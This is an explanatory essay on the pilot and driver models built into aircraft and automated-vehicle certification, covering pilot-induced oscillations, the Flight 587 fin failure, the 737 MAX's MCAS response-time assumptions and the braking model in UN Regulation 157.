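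Data from a later test showed why the careful approach had revealed nothing. Until the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot was flying in formation with the tanker, to an accuracy of feet. The pilot then switched to aiming at the basket, to an accuracy of inches, and the stick movements became three times as large. The new task had changed the pilot's gain, although the aircraft was the same. A model fitted to the approach would have matched the pilot's behaviour very well until the final second or two.

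### Which oscillations a pilot model could predict

The National Research Council sorted oscillations into three categories, according to what happens to the aircraft's response.

| Category | The aircraft's response | What analysis could do in 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I, linear | Stays the same throughout, usually with too much lag or too much sensitivity | Criteria existed and worked best on conventional control systems |
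| II, rate-limited | Gains lag once a surface reaches its limit of speed or position | Could explain events, but had no reliable criteria for clearing a new design |
| III, mode-switching | Changes abruptly, for example when the control system changes mode | Had no reliable criteria, so developers had to search in simulators and in flight |

Pilot models suit linear oscillations because they assume that neither the pilot nor the aircraft changes during the event. Under that assumption, an engineer can calculate how much lag the loop can have before it oscillates. Even so, in one helicopter experiment, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay produced a clear tendency to oscillate, although the standard criterion rated the helicopter as adequate for its mission. One possible explanation is that the helicopter's motion was shaking the pilot's arm, and with it the stick, an effect the criterion didn't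 include.

Engineers can use the same pilot model to analyse rate-limited oscillations, but they also need to know how large the pilot's movements will be. In 1997 Holger Duda, a German flight control researcher, published a criterion for these oscillations based on where the loop is operating when a limiter first becomes active. The criterion extends prediction to the rate limit itself, but the engineer still has to decide how far and how fast a pilot might move the stick.

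Mode-switching oscillations are the hardest to model, because the aircraft has at least two sets of characteristics, one before the change and one after it. For a time after the change, the pilot keeps flying as if the aircraft still had its earlier characteristics, and models with constant parameters don't cover that period.

### The YF-22 and the JAS 39

On 25 April 1992 a YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for a photo session. On the second pass, the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear, and at about 40 feet (12 metres) the aircraft began to pitch up and down. It hit the runway after four or five oscillations. The pilot got out safely and at first mistakenly thought that something had broken.

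Raising the gear had changed the command gradient, which sets how much pitching a given stick movement produces. The new gradient was far steeper than the designers intended for low, slow flight, and small stick movements were enough to move the tail at close to its maximum speed of 60 degrees per second. The oscillation had a frequency of 4.2 radians per second. At that frequency, a tail moving at full speed would swing about 22 degrees each way, and the recorded swing was about 20 degrees.

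Steep gradients are dangerous even without a rate limit. Many fly-by-wire aircraft respond gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more strongly to large ones. In a National Research Council example, the gradient triples beyond a certain point. A pilot who is tracking something tightly typically has a gain margin of about 1.5, so a 50 per cent increase in gain brings the loop to the edge of instability. Moving the stick a third further than the point where the gradient steepens is enough to produce that increase.

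No one had found this problem because the analysis covered only flights in which the crew followed the test procedures. The YF-22 could swivel its engine nozzles to help it pitch, and engineers had not designed or analysed the control laws for low, slow flight with this feature on. The procedures therefore required the team to turn it off at low altitude, but on this flight the team left it on.

Simulators would probably not have helped. The accident review team tried and failed to recreate the oscillation with pilots in a simulator that didn't move. Linear analysis after the accident suggested the aircraft might have been prone to oscillation in this condition, but engineers questioned the result, partly because the control surfaces had spent so much of the event at their rate limits.

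A Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a public display at the Stockholm Water Festival in 1993. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings before accelerating past the crowd. This drove the control surfaces to the limit of their travel and then of their speed, and the aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected. The pilot reversed the stick, again demanding more than the surfaces could deliver. The control system also needed those surfaces to keep the aircraft stable, which it could no longer do once they had reached their limits.

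Analysis showed that the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitching had risen from less than 0.1 seconds to around 0.8, too long for any pilot to control a fighter closely. The nose rose to a steep angle, and the pilot ejected 5.9 seconds into the event. Nobody in the crowd was hurt. The aircraft didn't settle into a regular oscillation, so a test for oscillations alone could have missed the problem.

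Saab, the manufacturer, later developed a test that revealed the build-up of delay that had caused the crash. The pilot, or a program, moves the stick from one stop to the other in pitch, up to about ten times, reversing it each time the aircraft reaches the peak of its response, while also moving it in roll. Nobody flies like this on purpose, and a pilot performing sensible tasks would seldom encounter the build-up, which may be why ordinary tests had missed it.

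The National Research Council concluded from these cases that "A pilot would never do that" is not a valid reason to leave inputs out of an analysis. It also found that developers had sometimes seen signs of trouble in simulations and dismissed them because the tasks seemed unlike real flying. The strength requirements for airliners left out some pilot inputs too.

### Seven seconds on Flight 587

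American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York's Kennedy airport on the morning of 12 November 2001, bound for Santo Domingo, with the first officer flying. It flew twice through the turbulent wake of a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 ahead of it. During the second encounter, the Airbus's vertical stabiliser, or fin, broke off. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

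The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The rudder pedals hardly moved during the first encounter, at about 9:15:36. In the second encounter, fifteen seconds later, the first officer turned the control wheel most of the way to the right and pushed the right pedal 1.7 inches. Over the next six and a half seconds, the pedals went 1.7 inches left, 1.7 right, 2.0 right, 2.4 left and 1.3 right.

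Each rudder reversal came while the aircraft was still swinging from the one before. The rudder moved about as far each time, but the sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel through the air, kept growing.

| Seconds after 9:15 | Rudder | Sideslip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53.2 | 11° left | About 4° left |
| 56.8 | 10.2° left | About 7° left |
| 58.4 | 10–11° right | 11–12° right |

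At 58.4 seconds the fitting at the right rear of the fin broke, and the rest followed almost at once.

The fin was as strong as it should have been. Its limit load, the greatest the designers expected in service, was a bending moment of about 860,000 newton-metres at the root. Regulations required the fin to survive 1.5 times that, or about 1.29 million. The NTSB estimated that it failed at 1.58 to 1.84 million, roughly twice the limit load. A structurally identical fin had broken at 1.68 million in a 1986 certification test.

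The A300-600's rudder pedals needed little effort at high speed. At 135 knots, a pilot had to push a pedal 4 inches, with 65 pounds of force, to get full rudder. At 250 knots, about the speed of the accident, a mechanical stop limited the rudder to 9.3 degrees, and the pilot could reach that stop with 1.2 inches and 32 pounds. The pedal didn't move at all below 22 pounds, so the pilot needed only 10 pounds more than that to reach the stop. On earlier versions of the A300, full rudder took 4 inches and 125 pounds at either speed. Measured by degrees of rudder per pound of force beyond what was needed to move the pedal, the A300-600 was about ten times as sensitive at 250 knots as those earlier versions. It and the Airbus A310 were the most sensitive of the types that the NTSB compared.

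### The pilot in the certification rule

To certify the fin, Airbus had to calculate the loads from a prescribed manoeuvre in which the pilot suddenly pushes one pedal as far as it will go and holds it there. The aircraft swings past its final sideslip angle, typically to 1.5 or 1.6 times that angle, then settles at it. The pilot then returns the rudder to the centre. The rule didn't require Airbus to calculate the loads from centring the rudder at the peak of the swing, or from pushing the opposite pedal.

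The rule therefore implicitly contains a model of the pilot, who makes one large input, waits for the aircraft to settle and releases the pedal. The wait greatly affects the load on the fin, because the forces from the rudder and the sideslip act in opposite directions and partly cancel while the pilot holds the pedal down. If the pilot reverses the rudder at the peak of the swing, the two forces add together.

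Engineers knew that this model of the pilot was a simplification. At the NTSB's public hearing, an Airbus specialist said that a single reversal would produce loads only "a little bit higher" than the rule's. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that repeated reversals at the right frequency could build up sideslip until they overloaded the aircraft, but that there had been no evidence since 1953 that the design loads were inadequate. The NTSB called the loss of an airliner's fin in flight extremely rare, if not unprecedented. The model had a good record of describing what nearly all pilots do.

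There were exceptions. A captain told investigators that the same first officer had reacted to wake turbulence in a Boeing 727 in 1997 by pushing the pedals "1-2-3, about that fast", and said he had never seen another pilot do it. But in a report to NASA's safety reporting system, a captain described a first officer in another 727, at 250 knots, who applied full rudder and aileron one way, then the other way three or four seconds later. The captain commended the first officer for it. Of 33 upsets that pilots reported to the same system over six months in 1995, 11 involved some use of the rudder in the recovery. We can't tell from this how many of those pilots reversed the rudder, but it makes reversals at high speed seem more plausible than the rule implied.

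Pilots also had official reasons to think that reversals were safe. An FAA handbook said that "any combination of flight control usage" should not overload an aircraft flying below its design manoeuvring speed. American's managing director of flight operations technical said that most of the company's pilots believed they could push right, left and right again below that speed. They also trusted the rudder limiter to protect the structure, but it limited how far the rudder could move, not how many times a pilot could reverse it. So the certification engineers were assuming that pilots would not do something an official handbook described as safe. This seems the most serious fault in the model, and anyone could have found it by comparing the two documents, without an experiment.

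### Was it the pilot, the training or the pedals?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course on recovering from upsets, as contributing factors. The board was divided over their order, and some members wanted the training listed first. Airbus and the French accident investigators objected to the weight the board gave to the design of the pedals, and pointed to the pilot's inputs and the training behind them.

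Good evidence supports their view. The 1997 incident involved a different type of aircraft, with much less sensitive pedals, and the first officer defended his pedal inputs by saying that American's course taught them, though the captain disagreed. Airbus estimated that on Flight 587 the first officer pushed with up to 140 pounds of force, when about 30 would have moved the pedal to its stop. A pilot who pushes that hard would get full rudder from most designs.

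Ronald Hess, a control engineer at the University of California, Davis, who specialises in models of pilots, offered another explanation, that coupling between pilot and aircraft may have caused the repeated inputs. This is plausible because a rudder rolls an airliner only indirectly, by first making it slip sideways, so a pilot who uses the pedals to level the wings adds lag to the loop. The pilot keeps pushing because the wings don't respond at once, and by the time the roll arrives it is too large and needs correcting the other way. The NTSB also considered whether the aircraft's response to the first push had triggered such coupling.

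Experiments after the accident support the idea that the pedals mattered. At Airbus's plant in Toulouse, three pilots worked the controls of an A300-600 on the ground, at settings for different speeds. Their average force was almost always above 65 pounds, even where much less would have reached the stop, and when asked for half of the available travel, they applied full rudder. Three pilots are a small sample, but the result fits earlier research on manual control. Operators match their gain to a vehicle by practising with it. Airline pilots rarely push the pedals far at 250 knots, and American didn't teach its pilots that the travel shrinks as speed rises, so they had no chance to adapt.

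Investigators got a more mixed result when they sat in NASA's largest motion simulator as it replayed the flight. Before the first pedal movement, they felt at most a barely perceptible push to the left, and nothing that would explain so large an input. After that movement, they felt strong sideways accelerations. Some runs replayed the same rudder movements with the older kind of system, in which the pedals travel further. The pedals moved so fast in those runs that some participants had trouble keeping their feet on them.

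On this evidence, coupling explains the first input poorly, and the pilot's habits and training explain it better. Coupling is a reasonable explanation for the later inputs, when the pilot had violent motions to respond to, but a pilot who had learned to work the pedals "1-2-3" would have produced a similar record. The data probably can't show which explanation is right, because in a closed loop the pilot's inputs cause the motion and the motion may cause the inputs. Laboratory experimenters deal with this problem by adding a target signal of known frequencies and recording for much longer than seven seconds. Flight 587's recorder stored the aircraft's heading and roll only once per second, and filtered its measurements of the rudder.

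Both accounts leave a designer with much the same problem. Whether the first officer was reacting to the aircraft's motion or acting out of habit, the pedals did not resist enough to make repeated full reversals difficult, and the certification rule did not cover the effect of such reversals on the fin.

### Prevention

The surest technical remedy for rate limiting is to prevent the control system from commanding the actuators to move faster than they can. Where that isn't practical, software can reduce the delay that rate limiting adds, as it does on the JAS 39. Designers can also lower the gain in the phase of flight where the trouble occurs. A Boeing 777 on its thirty-fifth test landing pitched up and down after touchdown, and Boeing traced the problem to a term in the control law that accumulates error over time. Engineers had the control law cut that term's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown,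 and pilots could then hold the nose steady.

None of the first five test pilots had found the 777 difficult to land. Test pilots adapt quickly and without noticing, so they can be unrepresentative of the pilots who will fly the aircraft later. The National Research Council therefore recommended testing new aircraft with many pilots, including some unfamiliar with the type, on tasks that require tight control. At least one pilot should have an aggressive style and be free to look for problems.

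A remedy also has to reach the aircraft in service. In April 1995 a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 rolled from side to side for 30 seconds while approaching Washington National Airport. About ten similar incidents had occurred with other A320s, and Airbus had already written a software change that made the aircraft less sensitive to the stick. Regulators hadn't made the change mandatory, and Northwest hadn't installed it. Northwest's pilots also didn't know about Airbus's advice to use a different flap setting in turbulence.

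After Flight 587, American, Airbus and Boeing all issued new guidance to pilots on using the rudder. In 2012 the FAA ordered operators of the A300-600 and A310 either to modify the rudder controls or to install a warning that tells pilots to stop making rudder inputs. In 2022 it added rudder reversals to the design rules, so manufacturers of new airliners with powered rudders must now show that the structure can withstand the loads from rapid pedal reversals. The new rule assumes a pilot who waits less before moving the pedals again than the earlier rules did, but who still follows a fixed sequence of movements. A real pilot who kept reversing the pedals for longer could still exceed the loads that the rule covers.

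## The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Like the rudder rules, Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX contained a model of a pilot. The modelled pilot notices within seconds that part of the tail is moving by itself and stops it. Real crews took longer to respond. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

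### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) is already high. Boeing compensated by slightly changing the aircraft's shape and adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots turn the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its path without a steady push or pull on the control column. They normally do this with switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor. If the trim is badly wrong, they have to hold the column against a heavy force.

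NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which trimmed the nose down in manual flight, with the flaps fully retracted, when the reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed down again. To stop it for good, they had to move two cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. They then had to trim by hand.

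### From a reaction time to a severity class

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function could fail and classify each failure by the severity of its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. The customary limits are one event in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could be catastrophic.

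The effect of a failure often depends on what the pilot does about it. An unwanted trim movement adds some work if the pilot stops it within seconds, but it can destroy the aircraft if nobody does. Boeing assumed a prompt response and classed unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as major.

According to the Indian news site ThePrint's account of the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the failure within one second and react within three more. Another account of the report, by the aviation website AirlineRatings, attributes the three seconds to FAA guidance. The NTSB quotes a passage from the FAA's flight test guide that tells manufacturers to assume the pilot will take "immediate action" to trim away any extra control force, but the passage gives no number of seconds.

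The three seconds also determined how far the stabiliser moved in Boeing's analysis. Boeing's engineers considered MCAS running for three seconds, which would turn the stabiliser by up to 0.81 degrees, according to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). They did not consider repeated activations. At that rate, 0.27 degrees per second, a pilot who reacts after eight seconds faces 2.16 degrees of unwanted trim. MCAS could command up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which takes a little over nine seconds. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

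Because the classification was only "major", Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analysis that might have revealed the design's problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The classification also allowed Boeing to design the system so that one faulty sensor could trigger it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a sensor fails and triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the maximum rate allowed for a major failure. For this to cause no more than one crash in a billion hours, crews could mishandle only one such failure in 10,000. Two of the three crews described below crashed. The assessment did not require anyone to estimate how often crews would mishandle the failure, because it assumed they would respond correctly.

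Boeing told the NTSB that it made four assumptions about pilots. Pilots would easily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it by using the controls in the normal way. Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and they would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing uses these assumptions for the flight controls of all its aircraft, and the assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

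Boeing concluded from these assumptions that crews would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. But MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser whenever the pilots used their trim switches, and started again five seconds after they had finished. A crew checking for a runaway would have found that the stabiliser still responded to their commands.

### A simulator test without the alerts

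Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check the hazard class. The engineers made the stabiliser move at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots noticed three signs of a trim problem: the trim wheel beside them was turning, the column was growing heavier and the nose was going down.

A failed angle-of-attack sensor causes many symptoms besides the trim movement. The aircraft's computers use the sensor to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's and first officer's instruments begin to show different values, which triggers alerts. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, starts on the side with the bad sensor. Boeing left these symptoms out of its tests because it was testing the response to the trim movement, whatever the cause. The omission matters because the extra alerts require different procedures. Pilots respond to an airspeed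 alert with the airspeed checklist, and they normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing.

In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Pilots reevaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included MCAS running to its maximum authority, but the Indonesian findings, as AirInsight quotes them, state that the simulator tests never considered the stabiliser reaching the 2.5-degree limit. Both could be true if the scenario allowed the full movement and the test pilots always stopped it early, though neither account says so.

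The US House transportation committee, which investigated the aircraft's certification, reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS operation and considered the result catastrophic. One slow response doesn't establish a typical time, but test pilots know an aircraft better than most airline crews do, so the delay was a good reason to measure more pilots before assuming a response within three or four seconds.

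### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had developed the same fault on its previous flight, on 28 October, with a different crew. Mechanics in Denpasar had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. After this had happened several more times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, tried them in the normal position again, saw the problem return and moved them back to cutout.

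That crew did what Boeing expected, but it took them three minutes and 40 seconds, according to ThePrint. After landing they reported the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, so the next crew had less information than they could have had. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped. Because of a software bug, it worked only on aircraft with an optional feature that Lion Air hadn't bought, according to the Anchorage Daily News.

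The recorders show how the next morning's flight went.

| Minutes after lift-off | Alerts and aircraft | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before | The captain's stick shaker starts and continues for most of the flight | |
| 0:04 | Airspeed indications disagree | The first officer reports this and asks whether to return; the captain doesn't answer |
| 0:32 | Altitude indications disagree (340 and 570 feet) | The captain acknowledges |
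| 0:57 | | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed; the first officer doesn't respond |
| 1:53 | The flaps finish retracting and MCAS trims down for about 10 seconds | |
| 2:04 | The aircraft descends and loses about 600 feet | The crew trim up for 5 seconds, having begun to extend the flaps again |
| 3:25 | Control-feel alert | The captain asks for the airspeed checklist |
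| 4:37 | | The first officer, who could not find it at first, starts reading it |
| 4:47 | The flaps are up again and MCAS restarts | The captain trims against it, again and again, for over five minutes |
| 10:14 | | The first officer takes control at the captain's request |
| 11:14 | The recording ends | |

The first nose-up trim came 11 seconds after the automatic movement began. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives the response time as about eight seconds for both Lion Air crews. The figure depends on what counts as a response. According to the Indonesian findings, the pilots reacted to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS, and pulled against it before using the trim switches. The investigators considered the delay in trimming understandable.

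The last minute also shows how much two pilots in the same cockpit can differ. The captain had been trimming up for several seconds after nearly every MCAS activation, which kept the aircraft close to level. After the first officer took over, MCAS ran four times for a total of 23 seconds, and he trimmed up five times for a total of 10 seconds. The trim reading fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the force he had to hold on the column rose to 93 pounds. By then the captain was talking to the controller about altitude. When the first officer said the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK.

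On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, the two sets of instruments disagreed and a general caution alert appeared. The crew tried to control the aircraft by keeping the autopilot engaged, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed the nose up, but not far enough to undo this. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed down again. The captain fully reversed this second movement, but not what remained of the first.

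The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. This was the right procedure, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were back in their normal position. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed down once more, and the aircraft pitched into its final descent.

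### The NTSB's argument

The NTSB published its report in September 2019, before Indonesia or Ethiopia had finished investigating the crashes. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, partly on the basis that they have designed the warnings and controls to minimise crew errors. To meet that condition, manufacturers need to know which warnings the crew will see. Boeing had not examined, on paper or in the simulator, how the combined alerts would affect a crew's choice of procedure, so the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions were inadequate.

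The NTSB also noted a similar pattern in the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. Research on emergencies suggests that this happens because several simultaneous alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so they may respond late or deal with the wrong problem first.

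The NTSB recommended that the FAA:

1. require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, considering every alert that the crew might see, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed;
2. require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified transport aircraft;
3. notify foreign regulators, so that they could check their own processes;
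4. develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
5. revise its regulations and guidance so that manufacturers have to use those methods;
6. develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure matters most;
7. require such tools on transport aircraft.

The last two recommendations would make the assumption easier to satisfy, because pilots decide faster when they know which failure to deal with first. In his US Senate testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) added that manufacturers were still certifying new designs with the process used to approve the original MCAS. The Indonesian investigators repeated all seven recommendations in their final report.

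When the NTSB announced the report, it stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. But when Ethiopia's final report appeared in 2022, US officials commented that the Ethiopian investigators had not examined the crew's performance enough. The US officials agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

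Several facts support critics of the Ethiopian crew. The crew left the engines at takeoff thrust, so the aircraft kept gaining speed, which increased the forces on the tail. They used the cutout switches before trimming the aircraft properly. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had also issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a bad sensor and told crews to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

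The crew's performance helps explain why this aircraft crashed while the Lion Air aircraft landed safely on 28 October, but it can't explain why all three crews, at two airlines, were slower than Boeing had assumed. Three flights are enough to reject an assumption that nearly every crew will respond within a few seconds, though too few to estimate an average response time. Even with the directive's written instructions, which the Lion Air crews lacked, the Ethiopian crew did not respond as Boeing had expected. The certification model can be wrong even if the pilot's actions were a cause of the accident, as with the assumptions about rudder use before Flight 587.

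### What regulators have changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under Section 105(a), manufacturers must tell the FAA about the failure modes of any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS did. They must also disclose later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, counts a change as material if it could undermine a human-factors assumption made in certification. A change like Boeing's 2016 extension of MCAS would probably qualify.

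The notice is interim guidance without the force of law, and more than five years after the Act the FAA was still working on the regulation. Disclosure makes it harder for a manufacturer to change a system without the FAA reconsidering the pilot's part in it, but the FAA still needs some way to judge whether pilots will respond as assumed.

The FAA's main rule on safety assessments since the accidents, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), deals mostly with other problems. It makes the criteria more consistent between systems and limits the risk from latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. A bad angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX, by contrast, set off several alerts at once. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none of the seven from 2019 is among them. However, one of the four, from 2014, asked the FAA to give its engineers guidance and training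 to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The advisory circular published with the rule contains this guidance. It should make it harder to leave an assumed three-second pilot response unexamined, but a manufacturer still has to find evidence to justify the number.

On 26 June 2026 the FAA published a proposal for further changes to the certification standards for transport aircraft. Comments are due by 24 September, according to the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* describes changes to cabin interiors, emergency exits, oxygen outlets and engine controls, but doesn't mention assumed pilot response. One somewhat relevant change would require manufacturers of propeller aircraft to include a means of keeping pilots from moving the power levers below flight idle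 in the air, unless the aircraft is certified for it. This would remove the need to predict whether a pilot will make that mistake.

### How long pilots take

A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that no method could estimate the probability of human error for a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that, given the research since then, better, validated methods for assessing how well a design tolerates pilots' errors probably already existed. However, *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA by researchers at the US government's Volpe Center, concluded that despite many attempts to model pilots, no valid method or source of data could reliably predict how they behave in actual operations.

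They did find some measurements, which vary enormously with the situation.

| Situation | Response time |
| --- | --- |
| Boeing's assumption for unwanted trim | 1 second to recognise, 3 to react |
| Instruction to avoid another aircraft, after 40 seconds of warning (simulator) | Under 2 seconds |
| The same kind of instruction in an earlier study (simulator) | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Alert that requires immediate action (simulator) | 8 to 11 seconds |
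| Automation levels the aircraft off unexpectedly (simulator) | 18 seconds on average, among pilots who solved the problem |
| Bird strike that disables both engines (NTSB's estimate for an A320 crew) | 35 seconds |

The figure of 8 to 11 seconds comes from flight simulations in the early 1980s, so it was available long before Boeing designed the 737 MAX. Pilots took two or three seconds to notice the alert, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to begin doing it. Of these steps, competing alerts are most likely to prolong the decision. In the tracking experiments behind the crossover model, delays were mostly well under a second because operators already knew which error to correct.

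The 18-second average leaves out the pilots who had the most trouble. In that experiment, controllers told pilots to speed up and descend, and the automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast. Only 7 of the 16 pilots understood what was happening and reduced speed. When the display showed that their input conflicted with the automation, all the pilots responded correctly, and sooner. The pilots came from a French aerospace school and had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automated functions, so the times may not apply to airline crews. Still, the benefit of an explicit cue supports the NTSB's request for better diagnostic tools.

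Cardosi and colleagues advise treating any simulator result as a best case. They also warn that more specific measurements generalise less to other situations, and manufacturers rarely publish their own data. The practical alternative is to test each design with representative pilots doing representative tasks in realistic conditions. But the FAA's evaluations of new aircraft usually involve only two or three crews besides its own pilots, too few to reveal an error that one crew in a hundred would make.

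The 2020 Act requires these evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, and pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the inclusion of airline pilots, but several were wary of including foreign ones, because the FAA doesn't control their training and would find it hard to interpret a failure. Pilots who speak English as a second language may also respond more slowly when using an English handbook. These are reasonable concerns about experimental design, but a manufacturer also needs to know about this variation. Both airlines that lost a 737 MAX were foreign, and a test limited to American crews would have given more consistent results without representing the full range of pilots who fly the aircraft.

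There is still no validated method for predicting how a crew will respond to an unfamiliar failure. Cardosi and colleagues recommend building a record of past FAA decisions and studying pilots' performance after an aircraft enters service. The FAA already holds a large collection of airline safety data, but before researchers could use it this way, the agency would have to remove identifying details and respect its agreements with the airlines.

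## Driver braking models as a standard for automated vehicles

The maker of an automated car has to show that the car performs at least as well as a human driver would, so regulators need a model of a human driver for comparison, which engineers call a reference driver model. Given the speeds and positions of the cars in an encounter, it predicts whether a competent human driver would have avoided a collision.

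A reference driver who reacts too slowly makes an automated car look safer than it is, because regulators then excuse the car for crashes that a person would have avoided. The opposite error made Boeing's 737 MAX look safer than it was, because the modelled pilot reacted faster than real crews.

### From a legal phrase to a calculation

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that "careful and competent" driving is already the benchmark for human drivers in British law. A court can apply the phrase to a single crash after hearing evidence about it. Engineers who test an automated car may simulate thousands of encounters, each with slightly different speeds and distances. They can't judge each one that way, so they need a calculation.

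*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a driver braking model for automated lane keeping systems. The systems steer, accelerate and brake without the driver, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it.

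Under the regulation, an active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines a collision as preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver would avoid it. Collisions that the simulated driver fails to avoid count as unpreventable, although an automated car may be able to avoid some of them.

The annex covers three situations: a car that cuts in, a car that pulls out of the lane to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes suddenly. Manufacturers and authorities can take guidance from either of two driver models. Both modelled drivers can brake but not steer. (Other parts of the regulation deal with handing control back to the person in the driving seat.)

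### Ten metres at 60 km/h

The regulation calls the simpler model "Performance model 1". Its delays never change, so "fixed-delay model" is a more descriptive name.

The modelled driver ignores the normal wandering of a car in the next lane while the car's centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of that lane. Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that it is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), an emergency stop on a dry road. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds.

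Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second until the automated car starts braking, and stops closing once the speeds match.

| Stage | Gap lost with a 0.75 s reaction delay | Gap lost with a 2 s reaction delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving the cut-in (0.4 s) | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |
| Reaction delay | 4.2 m | 11.1 m |
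| Braking builds up (0.6 s) | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match (0.4 s) | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Total | 10 m | 17 m |

The modelled driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 10 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. A driver with a reaction delay of 2 seconds would need 17 metres. If the regulation used that delay instead, a manufacturer whose car crashed after a cut-in between 10 and 17 metres ahead could call the crash unpreventable, even though the current modelled driver would have avoided it.

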